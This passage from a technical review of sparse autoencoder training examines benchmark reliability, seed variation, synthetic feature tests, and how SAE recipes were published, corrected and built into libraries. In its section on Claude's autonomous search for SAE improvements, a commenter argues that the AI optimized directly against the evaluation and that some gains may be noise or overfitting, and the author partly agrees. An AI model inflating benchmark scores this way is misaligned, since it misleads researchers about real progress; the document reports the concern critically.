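| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing the latents for gender repairs a classifier of professions that relied on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |
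| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and spares other knowledge |

One study trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. On Gemma, at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealed and ReLU SAEs. P-annealed SAEs gradually change the form of the sparsity penalty during training.

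The SAEs ranked differently on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth on reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics at L0 values between 40 and 200. P-annealed SAEs consistently beat gated ones on absorption, although gated SAEs recovered more loss. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best scores of all when a classifier could use only one latent.

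Widening the SAEs generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but it worsened absorption for every kind except Matryoshka, where absorption barely changed. SCR fell for most kinds and generally rose for Matryoshka. SAEs of all widths were trained on the same number of tokens, so the widest may have been further from convergence, but the Matryoshka SAEs had the same limit and still improved.

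The results also depend on the language model. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because a small model represents concepts such as professions less clearly. The study compares whole architectures, so it does not test finer choices such as warmup or the decoder norm.

### How much of a benchmark score is noise

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the evaluations five times on one trained SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. Chanin used the spread in scores to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. This threshold was 0.035 for probing with one latent and 0.004 for sae-probes, a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. For TPP with 50 latents removed, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

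SCR and TPP had worse problems. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features of artificial data, and SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs even at the metric's standard setting. Chanin advises against using either metric. Two of the five metrics that favored Matryoshka SAEs are therefore weak evidence for them. The other three are RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, but the audit did not cover absorption.

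The audit also tested a choice similar to those SAE trainers usually face, the number of nested groups in a Matryoshka SAE. Chanin trained variants with four different numbers of groups, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the others were two versions of sae-probes and one RAVEL score. On nine metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. If the variants were equally good, this would happen by chance 38% of the time, or on about ten of the 27 metrics that did not reliably distinguish them. A researcher who trained each variant once and compared them on one of those nine metrics would mostly have been measuring differences between seeds.

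### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *SynthSAEBench* uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, each a direction in 768 dimensions. Most of the features form trees, where a child such as "dog" can be present only if its parent "animal" is, and siblings are never present together. Some features occur together more often than chance, and a few are much more common than the rest. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of SAEs for language models.

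Two scores compare the latents with the true features. The first is F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). If a feature occurs on 100 inputs, and its latent fires on 80 of those and 20 others, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. The second, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity of their directions.

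The best SAEs, again Matryoshka SAEs, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels, averaged 0.974. The probes had an advantage because SAEs never see labels, but the comparison shows that a linear classifier can detect these features much better than the SAEs do. Nonlinear features cannot explain the SAEs' lower scores, because every feature is a linear direction by construction.

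Ranking the SAEs by reconstruction also gave the wrong order here. Matryoshka SAEs had poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but low F1 and MCC. When *SynthSAEBench* put the features in fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, matching pursuit explained even more of the variance while its F1 and MCC fell, because it was using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error. This is another reason to choose a weak encoder, as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023.

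The main comparison used five seeds at each L0. For most SAEs, the spread between seeds was too small to see on the plots, so architecture and L0 affected the results on this data much more than the seed did. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so L0 affects when an SAE's latents fire as well as how well it reconstructs.

*SynthSAEBench* also tested a different auxiliary loss while keeping the architecture the same. Ordinary AuxK trains dead latents on the error of the full SAE. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents must also reconstruct the input on their own, which leaves a much larger error. Giving each nested group its own auxiliary loss, based on that group's error, reduced the number of dead latents and improved the features, especially at low L0.

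Even when the true features are known, an SAE can improve on one measure and get worse on another. When the strength of each feature varied more between inputs, every kind of SAE scored higher on MCC, because the feature directions were easier to learn, but lower on F1, because weak occurrences were harder to distinguish from interference.

### Claude's search for improvements

The experiment in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* used this benchmark as a target. Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a loop: it proposed an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report, while the post's author occasionally edited a list of suggestions. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97, the level of the probes, within another day. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Five changes helped:

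| Change | How it works | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Lower $k$ during training | Starts with more active latents than the target | An option in the author's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Block some gradients between nested groups | Smaller groups learn from the full SAE's error but not from intermediate groups' errors | An option in the code, with a hint from the author |
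| LISTA encoder | Corrects the latent values once, using the reconstruction error | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| TERM loss | Gives slightly more weight to inputs with a high loss | Claude, from a paper on SAEs for rare concepts |
| Sort latents by frequency | Puts the latents that fire most often in the smallest groups | The author |

The LISTA encoder was the most original. It encodes the input and selects the strongest latents as usual, then decodes them and subtracts the reconstruction from the input. It passes the remaining error through the encoder weights, adds 0.3 times the output to the pre-activations, and selects the strongest latents again.

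For example, suppose latent A points along (1, 0), latent B points along (0.6, 0.8), and the input is (1, 0), so only A's feature is present. Because the directions overlap, the first pass gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0.6. Their reconstruction is (1.36, 0.48), an error of (−0.36, −0.48). The correction lowers A by 11%, to 0.89, and B's false activation by 30%, to 0.42, so B is more likely to lose its place among the selected latents.

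Using more than three corrections, or a learned step size instead of 0.3, explained more variance but tracked the true features less well. Matching pursuit showed the same pattern.

On language models, the LISTA encoder seemed to break at a step size of 0.3. With smaller steps, the author could not distinguish its effect from noise. A proper test would cost $1,000 or more per change and might still be inconclusive, because the metrics often disagree. For example, the post describes TPP improving while SCR gets worse. Chanin advises against using either metric.

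A commenter objected that Claude had optimized directly against the evaluation, and that many reported gains from automated research are probably noise, since an AI can try far more ideas than a person. The commenter cited another automated search in which the last improvement was a change of random seed. The author agreed that there was probably "a lot of that happening in this study too" and warned against assuming the changes would help on language models, but still thought such searches were worthwhile if even a tenth of the results were insightful.

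Scores on this benchmark vary little between seeds, so seed noise can hardly explain the whole rise from 0.88 to 0.97, though it could explain the smallest gains, such as the one from TERM loss. Overfitting to one artificial dataset is a more serious concern, and the author suspects it accounts for part of the success.

A higher F1 also doesn't require different features. Another reader, also using Claude, reached an F1 of 0.989 by applying a rule after training that switches off active latents that don't help the reconstruction. The rule removed about a third of the active latents but left the decoder unchanged, so it could not have changed the MCC. MCC is therefore better evidence that Claude's search changed the feature directions. The author trained a decoder on the true feature values and estimated an MCC ceiling of about 0.87 for an SAE of this width. The search closed about two-thirds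 of the gap to that ceiling.

### Same recipe, different seed

Two SAEs trained with different recipes may have different latents for reasons other than the recipe. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

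Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

The latents that did not recur were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to recur. Methods that revive dead latents may mostly add ones that rarely fire, and those are the hardest to separate from the effects of the seed.

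Latents overlapped less between training runs as width or $k$ increased, and more with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose report that the difference between ReLU and TopK remained when they controlled for sparsity. Higher overlap does not prove that the L1 latents are closer to the model's own features, since a training method can produce the same error every time.

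Bricken and colleagues had reported a more optimistic result in 2023. They trained two one-layer language models from different seeds, trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each, and matched every latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations were most similar. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. The matching had no threshold and several latents could have the same partner, so this median does not measure the share of latents that the SAEs had in common. The SAEs were also small and used an L1 penalty, two conditions under which Paulo and Belrose found more overlap.

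An undisclosed seed can affect other researchers' results. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed. They think another group's success in matching latents between adjacent layers of that collection probably depended on the shared seed.

The order of the training data also matters. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* trained eight pairs of TopK SAEs on two neighboring layers of Pythia-70M. Six pairs had different starting weights, while the other two had the same starting weights but saw the data in different orders. All eight reconstructed the activations almost equally well, leaving 10.90% to 10.94% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 15.5% to 15.6% at the second.

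The study compared the runs' attribution graphs, which record how strongly each latent at one layer affects each latent at the next. It measured how well one run's graph could be rebuilt from another's, with a score of 1 for an exact match. Between runs with different starting weights, the score was 0.22 when each latent was paired with at most one counterpart, and 0.57 when each latent was written as a combination of a few latents from the other run. Different runs therefore seem to capture much of the same structure but divide it among their latents differently.

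For the part of the graph that involved only the first run's active latents, the score was 0.85 when the second run could use all its latents and 0.47 when it could use only its active ones. The drop was 0.38 between runs with different starting weights and 0.34 for the only pair that differed just in data order. Most of the drop came from latents just below the TopK cutoff. Although it is a single pair, the data-order result suggests that fixing the starting weights would not make two SAEs comparable latent by latent. Paulo and Belrose kept the data order fixed, so their 42% may overstate the overlap between two ordinary runs.

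### SAEs trained on randomized models

Interpretable latents might also reflect the text more than what the language model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on one-layer models with randomized weights. The automated interpretability scores of these SAEs differed clearly from those of SAEs for trained models.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the randomized models kept the weights from before training, and others had random weights of the same typical size as the trained ones. A further control kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random input vector each time it appeared. Scores for this last control were near chance. Scores for the randomized models were often close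 to those for the trained models, especially at the largest sizes. The wider gap for small models fits the 2023 result.

Latents from randomized models tended to fire on one token or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network still gives each word a recognizable activation, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and a language model can easily describe that latent. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores cannot show whether SAEs learn more from trained models.

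Evidence for a training choice is weaker when it rests on interpretability scores, because a choice that produced more single-word latents might make an SAE look more interpretable while revealing less about the model's computations. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features matched trained ones on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing.

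### Which choices exceed seed variation

The best evidence that training choices change the features found is for architecture and L0. Both had far larger effects than the seed did on artificial data, where researchers could check the latents against the truth. On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin found that sae-probes could also distinguish BatchTopK from Matryoshka SAEs, each at $k = 50$ and $k = 100$, but he trained each SAE from only one seed. The number of nested groups in a Matryoshka SAE had a real but small effect across three seeds.

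Choices that prevent dead latents almost certainly matter on models where many latents die. In one of Wang and colleagues' SAEs, almost half the latents died without AuxK and almost none died with it, a difference that seeds are unlikely to explain. It is less certain that the revived latents represent useful features. The most direct evidence comes from Simon and colleagues' work on a protein model, where centering the activations helped an SAE match more known biological concepts than a much wider SAE trained without centering. That result needs repeating over several seeds.

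Claude's search and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, both on artificial data, support lowering $k$ during training. No one has tested whether doing so on language models changes the features more than a new seed would. That comparison is also missing for learning-rate warmup and decay, Adam's settings, the gradient correction for unit-length decoders, and the norm-weighted penalty. Researchers have judged these choices mainly by loss, L0, loss recovered or the number of dead latents, so they may improve an SAE without changing its features any more than a new seed would.

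A direct test would need only four SAEs, trained with two seeds for each of two recipes, all at the same width and L0. If the four pairs with different recipes shared about as many latents as the two pairs with the same recipe, there would be no sign that the recipe had changed the features. Detecting anything smaller than a large effect would take more seeds.

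## How the recipes were published and reproduced

To run that test, a researcher needs every setting in both recipes, but few SAE recipes were published complete. Their parts appeared in web articles, monthly notes, forum posts and code, and conference papers followed months later.

### Where researchers published

Bricken and colleagues published their paper on 4 October 2023 as a web article on Anthropic's site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The site publishes comments alongside its papers, some from people who reviewed an early draft and others added long after publication. Because readers could easily miss the late ones, Anthropic listed recent comments in its January 2024 update. Nanda's replication was the long version of one such comment.

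Most later changes to the recipe appeared in *Circuits Updates*, which Anthropic published in most months of early 2024. Each update opens with a request to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper. Anthropic repeats this request on the company web page that links to the April post. The readership was small enough for this informal tone. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, and its own team had 17 people.

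Google DeepMind copied the format for work that did not yet meet its standard for a paper. The team tried to state how confident it was in each result and warned that it expected "to be wrong about at least some of the things" in the post.

Other researchers wrote on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Marks and Mueller released SAEs for Pythia-70M and the code used to train them in *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*. OpenAI instead published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* as a preprint in June 2024 and at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

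| Date | Source | What it recommended or withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Recommended resampling, unit-length decoder columns and much more data |
| December 2023 | Conmy | Recommended learning-rate warmup at the start and after each resampling |
| January 2024 | Anthropic | Recommended ghost gradients in place of resampling |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Recommended a new β1 and pruning; set aside the tanh penalty |
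| March 2024 | Anthropic | Withdrew ghost gradients, the new β1 and pruning |
| April 2024 | Anthropic | Recommended free decoder norms and a norm-weighted penalty; dropped resampling |
| April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Corrected ghost gradients but kept resampling; adopted a β1 of zero |
| 21 May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Applied the April recipe to Claude 3 Sonnet |
| June 2024 | *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | Recommended TopK, AuxK and the transposed start |
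| August 2024 | Anthropic | Described ways to evaluate how interpretable features are |
| January 2025 | Anthropic | Recommended JumpReLU with a tanh penalty and a penalty on silent latents |

### Quick replications and published failures

Ghost gradients spread within weeks of the January post. The developer of the public GPT-2 Small SAEs used them in training, and an outside contributor added them to Marks and Mueller's code. By April, Google DeepMind had replicated the method, found it worse than resampling and published a correction. The GPT-2 release, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, included the weights, training code and training curves. Releasing only the weights would have hidden a misplaced ReLU, a bug visible only in the code.

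The informal posts also contain results that a paper would probably have left out. Anthropic reported its ghost gradients bug and the failure of its tanh penalty. In January 2024, it described an earlier attempt to find features in small networks that classify handwritten digits, which the team had expected to be easier than finding them in language models. But low reconstruction error required either many active features per image or almost as many features as there were images, and the team moved on. Google DeepMind reported that SAEs trained on two kinds of toy model had not been useful for testing methods.

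Outsiders also published failures. Marks and Mueller followed an idea in Anthropic's May 2023 update and replaced the L1 penalty with one based on entropy, which measures how evenly activity is spread over the latents. The latents then either stopped firing or fired on nearly every input.

Anthropic also used its updates to comment publicly on other groups' work. In March 2024, it discussed SAEs that He, Ge and colleagues had trained on a model that plays the board game Othello. These SAEs had between 60 and 100 active latents on average, while the model activations they were trained on had only 128 dimensions. Anthropic warned that, in its experience, the weaker latent activations in such SAEs tend to mix several meanings, and suggested repeating the work with sparser SAEs.

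### Advice withdrawn before its replacement appeared

Publishing this way could leave readers without a current recipe. In its March 2024 post, Anthropic withdrew ghost gradients and several other changes, but planned to describe their replacements only after it had "vetted them further". It did not describe them until the April post.

The withdrawal was also hard for other groups to apply. Anthropic still thought that ghost gradients had improved the training process it used at the time. A group still using the 2023 recipe could not tell whether ghost gradients would help, because that depended on changes the group had not seen. Google DeepMind's SAEs, for example, still sometimes benefited from the β1 setting that Anthropic had withdrawn.

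Holding back untested changes is reasonable, but Anthropic had applied a lower standard in January, when it recommended ghost gradients a month before reporting their weak results on larger models. If it had waited, it could have included that limit in the recommendation, but Google DeepMind's correction would have been delayed.

Anthropic's team vetted its recipes but did not test each part individually. It acknowledged this in April and again in January 2025, when it offered its newer recipe as a starting point for outside groups. Researchers could copy either recipe whole, but if they had to change something, they had little evidence about which parts depended on each other.

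*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the equations and the sparsity coefficient but refers readers to the informal April post for the full training details, and the May 2026 edition still does. A reader who wants the optimizer settings for the largest SAEs Anthropic had described therefore has to rely on the default values in a post that Anthropic asked people not to treat as a paper.

### How corrections reach readers

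Authors marked their later changes in different ways:

| Page | Notice | Date on notice | Earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2024 | Views on ghost gradients have changed; see March | None | Still there |
| Anthropic, February 2024 | Views on ghost gradients, β1 and pruning have changed; see March | None | Still there |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | The range for the initial weights was wrong | None | Replaced, but quoted in the notice |
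| Marks and Mueller | The reconstruction errors were wrong; better SAEs are available | February 2024 | Replaced |

The January 2025 notice is the most useful of these because it gives both the wrong formula and the right one, so anyone with older code can check which one it uses. The notice would be more useful with a date, which would show whether someone copied the recipe before or after the correction.

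Marks and Mueller dated their notice but did not keep the old numbers. A comment below their post reports that switching off 2,041 frequently active latents in one SAE left it with a mean squared error of 0.27. In the corrected table, the same SAE has an error of 0.018 with no latents switched off. The two numbers are not comparable if the comment predates the correction, and the page does not show whether it does.

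The 2024 notices only help people who return to the original page, since a copy saved in January 2024 doesn't have one. For ghost gradients, the notice leads readers to the March post, which still describes the replacement as something Anthropic intends to publish, so they have to find the April post themselves.

Papers that cite an update have the same problem. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) lists the April 2024 update as one of its three references. If Anthropic later changed that page, the paper's readers would get no notice. Preprint servers keep numbered versions, so a citation can identify the exact text. For a web page, authors can give the date they read it or link to an archived copy.

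Translations can also contain outdated advice. Nous Research's *SAELens* is a set of instructions for AI agents on using the SAELens library. Its English edition says that the library has removed ghost gradients, but its Chinese edition still turns them on in its example of fixing a high share of dead latents.

### From posts to working code

Most people who trained SAEs used whatever recipe their library implemented. Marks and Mueller's code became one of the main libraries. Their first post lists where they followed Anthropic's 2023 recipe and where they departed from it. They could not store activations for the whole dataset, so they drew batches at random from a buffer holding a few thousand passages and refilled it when it was half empty. They also warmed up the learning rate, because Adam otherwise killed too many latents in the first few steps.

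Other settings were guesses. Marks and Mueller trained on MLP outputs instead of neurons, so they could not simply reuse Anthropic's sparsity coefficients. L0 rose above 170 in the last three layers with a coefficient of 0.001, and only 12% to 23% of latents were alive with a coefficient of 0.003 and four times as many latents.

They also had to fit Anthropic's resampling schedule into a run a tenth as long. They resampled every 30,000 steps, the last time at step 90,000 of 100,000, and suspected, with very low confidence, that resampling so late caused a group of latents to fire too often. Newly reset latents tend to fire often at first, and the last ones had only 10,000 steps to settle, compared with 900,000 in Anthropic's run.

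The comments on the post led to changes in the code. Conmy asked whether the warmup was repeated after each resampling. It was not, but Marks added this after reading Conmy's suggestion, so only the warmup at the start was an independent discovery. Conmy also suggested that the SAEs got worse in later layers because activations grow with depth. The *dictionary_learning* library later gained an option to scale activations to a mean squared norm of 1. In its documentation, Marks, Karvonen and Mueller call this very helpful for reusing hyperparameters across layers and models.

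The library has a separate trainer for each published method, including the 2023 recipe, gated SAEs, TopK and JumpReLU, so users can compare recipes from different years without rebuilding the old ones. Its documentation defines the reported statistics. A latent counts as alive if it fires on at least one of 8,192 random tokens, so a latent that fires once per 10,000 tokens has a 44% chance of being missed. One of the released SAEs has only 12% of its latents alive by this measure, but the other 88% are not necessarily dead in Anthropic's sense.

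The documentation's example for training an SAE sets a learning rate of 0.001 but leaves the sparsity coefficient at the code's default, so a user who copies the example gets that value without seeing it.

*SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024), by contrast, removed old methods. It is a library with many contributors that also loads public SAEs and displays their features. Its developers decided that the number of options was confusing new users, so in version 6 they removed ghost gradients, unit-length decoder columns and every initialization of the decoder bias except zero. Old scripts that use these options won't run until they are changed, so their users find out that the advice has changed, whereas updating a web article would not alert people who still follow the old version.

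Simplifying the library also turned tentative advice into fixed rules. Anthropic had published no separate test of the norm-weighted penalty, but the SAELens developers now apply it to every L1 SAE because it is "always the right thing to do". Starting the decoder bias at zero is harmless on many language models, but not on the protein model that Simon and colleagues studied. Version 6 is meant to support models other than language models, where starting at zero is most likely to matter. Users who need a centered start must now center the activations themselves or change the code.

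Even SAELens's own example mixes recipes, using the April 2024 values for the sparsity coefficient, learning rate and batch size but subtracting the decoder bias from the input, as in 2023. It trains on 100 million tokens, about an eighth of the April default at that batch size. Version 6 raised the default bandwidth for JumpReLU SAEs from 0.001 to 0.05 and their default starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01. A paper that reports using "SAELens defaults" therefore has to give the version number too.

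OpenAI released code and SAEs for open models with its paper, but other groups still wrote their own versions. OpenAI used neither learning-rate warmup nor decay, while EleutherAI's *sparsify* (2024), a TopK library that roughly follows OpenAI's recipe, uses both. Karl Li's trainer for *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* also follows OpenAI's recipe, but takes the warmup from sparsify and leaves out the decay.

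### Whether peer review would have helped

Reviewers could have asked for comparisons missing from Anthropic's posts, such as a test of the norm-weighted penalty alone. They might also have noticed that the January 2025 post gives two values for the final sparsity coefficient, or that the April 2024 post does not define normalized MSE. They would probably have required a paper on ghost gradients to include results on larger models, where the method's advantage disappeared.

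OpenAI's paper partly supports this view. It tests AuxK and the transposed start separately and together, which no Anthropic post does for its own changes. But those tests were already in the June 2024 preprint, and the conference version's abstract repeats the preprint's claims about dead latents, scaling laws and the release of code almost word for word. The stronger evidence seems to have come from OpenAI's decision to write a full paper, with little visible contribution from the reviewers.

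Conference review is also slow, usually taking several months. Anthropic withdrew ghost gradients two months after recommending them, so a reviewed version would have come out after Anthropic had stopped using the method. Google DeepMind would have started its replication later, unless Anthropic had also released a preprint.

Reviewers are unlikely to catch many of the mistakes that misled people most, such as the wrong range for the initial weights, the confusion between summed and averaged errors, and the ReLU placed before an exponential. Finding these usually means running the code or comparing it with the formula, and few reviewers have time for either. Working code from Anthropic would have settled the first two on the day of publication. Review would have been more useful for the untested claims about which changes mattered.

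### Training details in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers could start from tested code instead of a written description. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* announced that dictionary_learning had eight tested SAE types and reproducible baselines for two language models. Training six SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on 200 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B cost about $1.20. At that price, researchers can afford to train an SAE with and without a proposed change, although evaluating the results properly costs far more.

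Many papers now describe part of their training recipe by naming a library. *sae for vlm*, the code for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), names dictionary_learning as its SAE implementation and provides a script for each group of experiments. This is more precise than a paragraph of settings, as long as readers know which revision of the library the paper used.

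Practical guides combine advice from several groups. In a guide updated in November 2025, Stevens recommends Anthropic's gradient clipping limit and mentions Google's cosine warmup, but uses a linear warmup followed by cosine decay. This schedule matches none of the laboratories' recipes, though readers can see where each part came from.

Reporting remains uneven. Several recent papers described earlier do not state a warmup or decay schedule, and Paulo and Belrose had to learn from Google DeepMind that all the *Gemma Scope* SAEs shared a seed. Among the public SAEs that Li used, one set has no stated amount of training data. Another, made with dictionary_learning, has a configuration file that lists 120,000 steps and 16,384 activations per batch. That makes 1.97 billion activations, which agrees with the 2 billion tokens in the library's documentation.

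Li's paper describes its training in great detail. Its appendix gives the optimizer settings, batch size, numerical precision, PyTorch version and exact number of training activations. The encoder weights start as uniform random numbers between $-1/\sqrt{512}$ and $1/\sqrt{512}$, the decoder starts as the encoder's transpose with columns scaled to length one, and both biases start at zero. The released code pins the revision of every model, SAE, tokenizer, dataset and library.

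The appendix also gives the formulas for the random seeds:

$$\text{encoder seed} = s_{\text{init}} + 7{,}919\,\ell, \qquad \text{shuffle seed} = 1{,}000{,}003\,s_{\text{shuffle}} + 10{,}007\,\ell + c ,$$

where $\ell$ is the layer and $c$ numbers the successive chunks of one million activations. The first run has $s_{\text{init}} = 100$ and $s_{\text{shuffle}} = 200$. At layer 3, its encoder seed is therefore 23,857, and the seed for its first chunk, numbered zero, is 200,030,621.

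In the list of seeds, the six runs with different starting weights have initialization seeds 100 to 105 and shuffle seeds 200 to 205, so they also saw the data in different orders. Differences between these runs therefore combine the effects of starting weights and data order. The remaining two runs share initialization seed 106 and have shuffle seeds 206 and 207, so comparing them isolates the effect of data order, but no two runs differ only in their starting weights.
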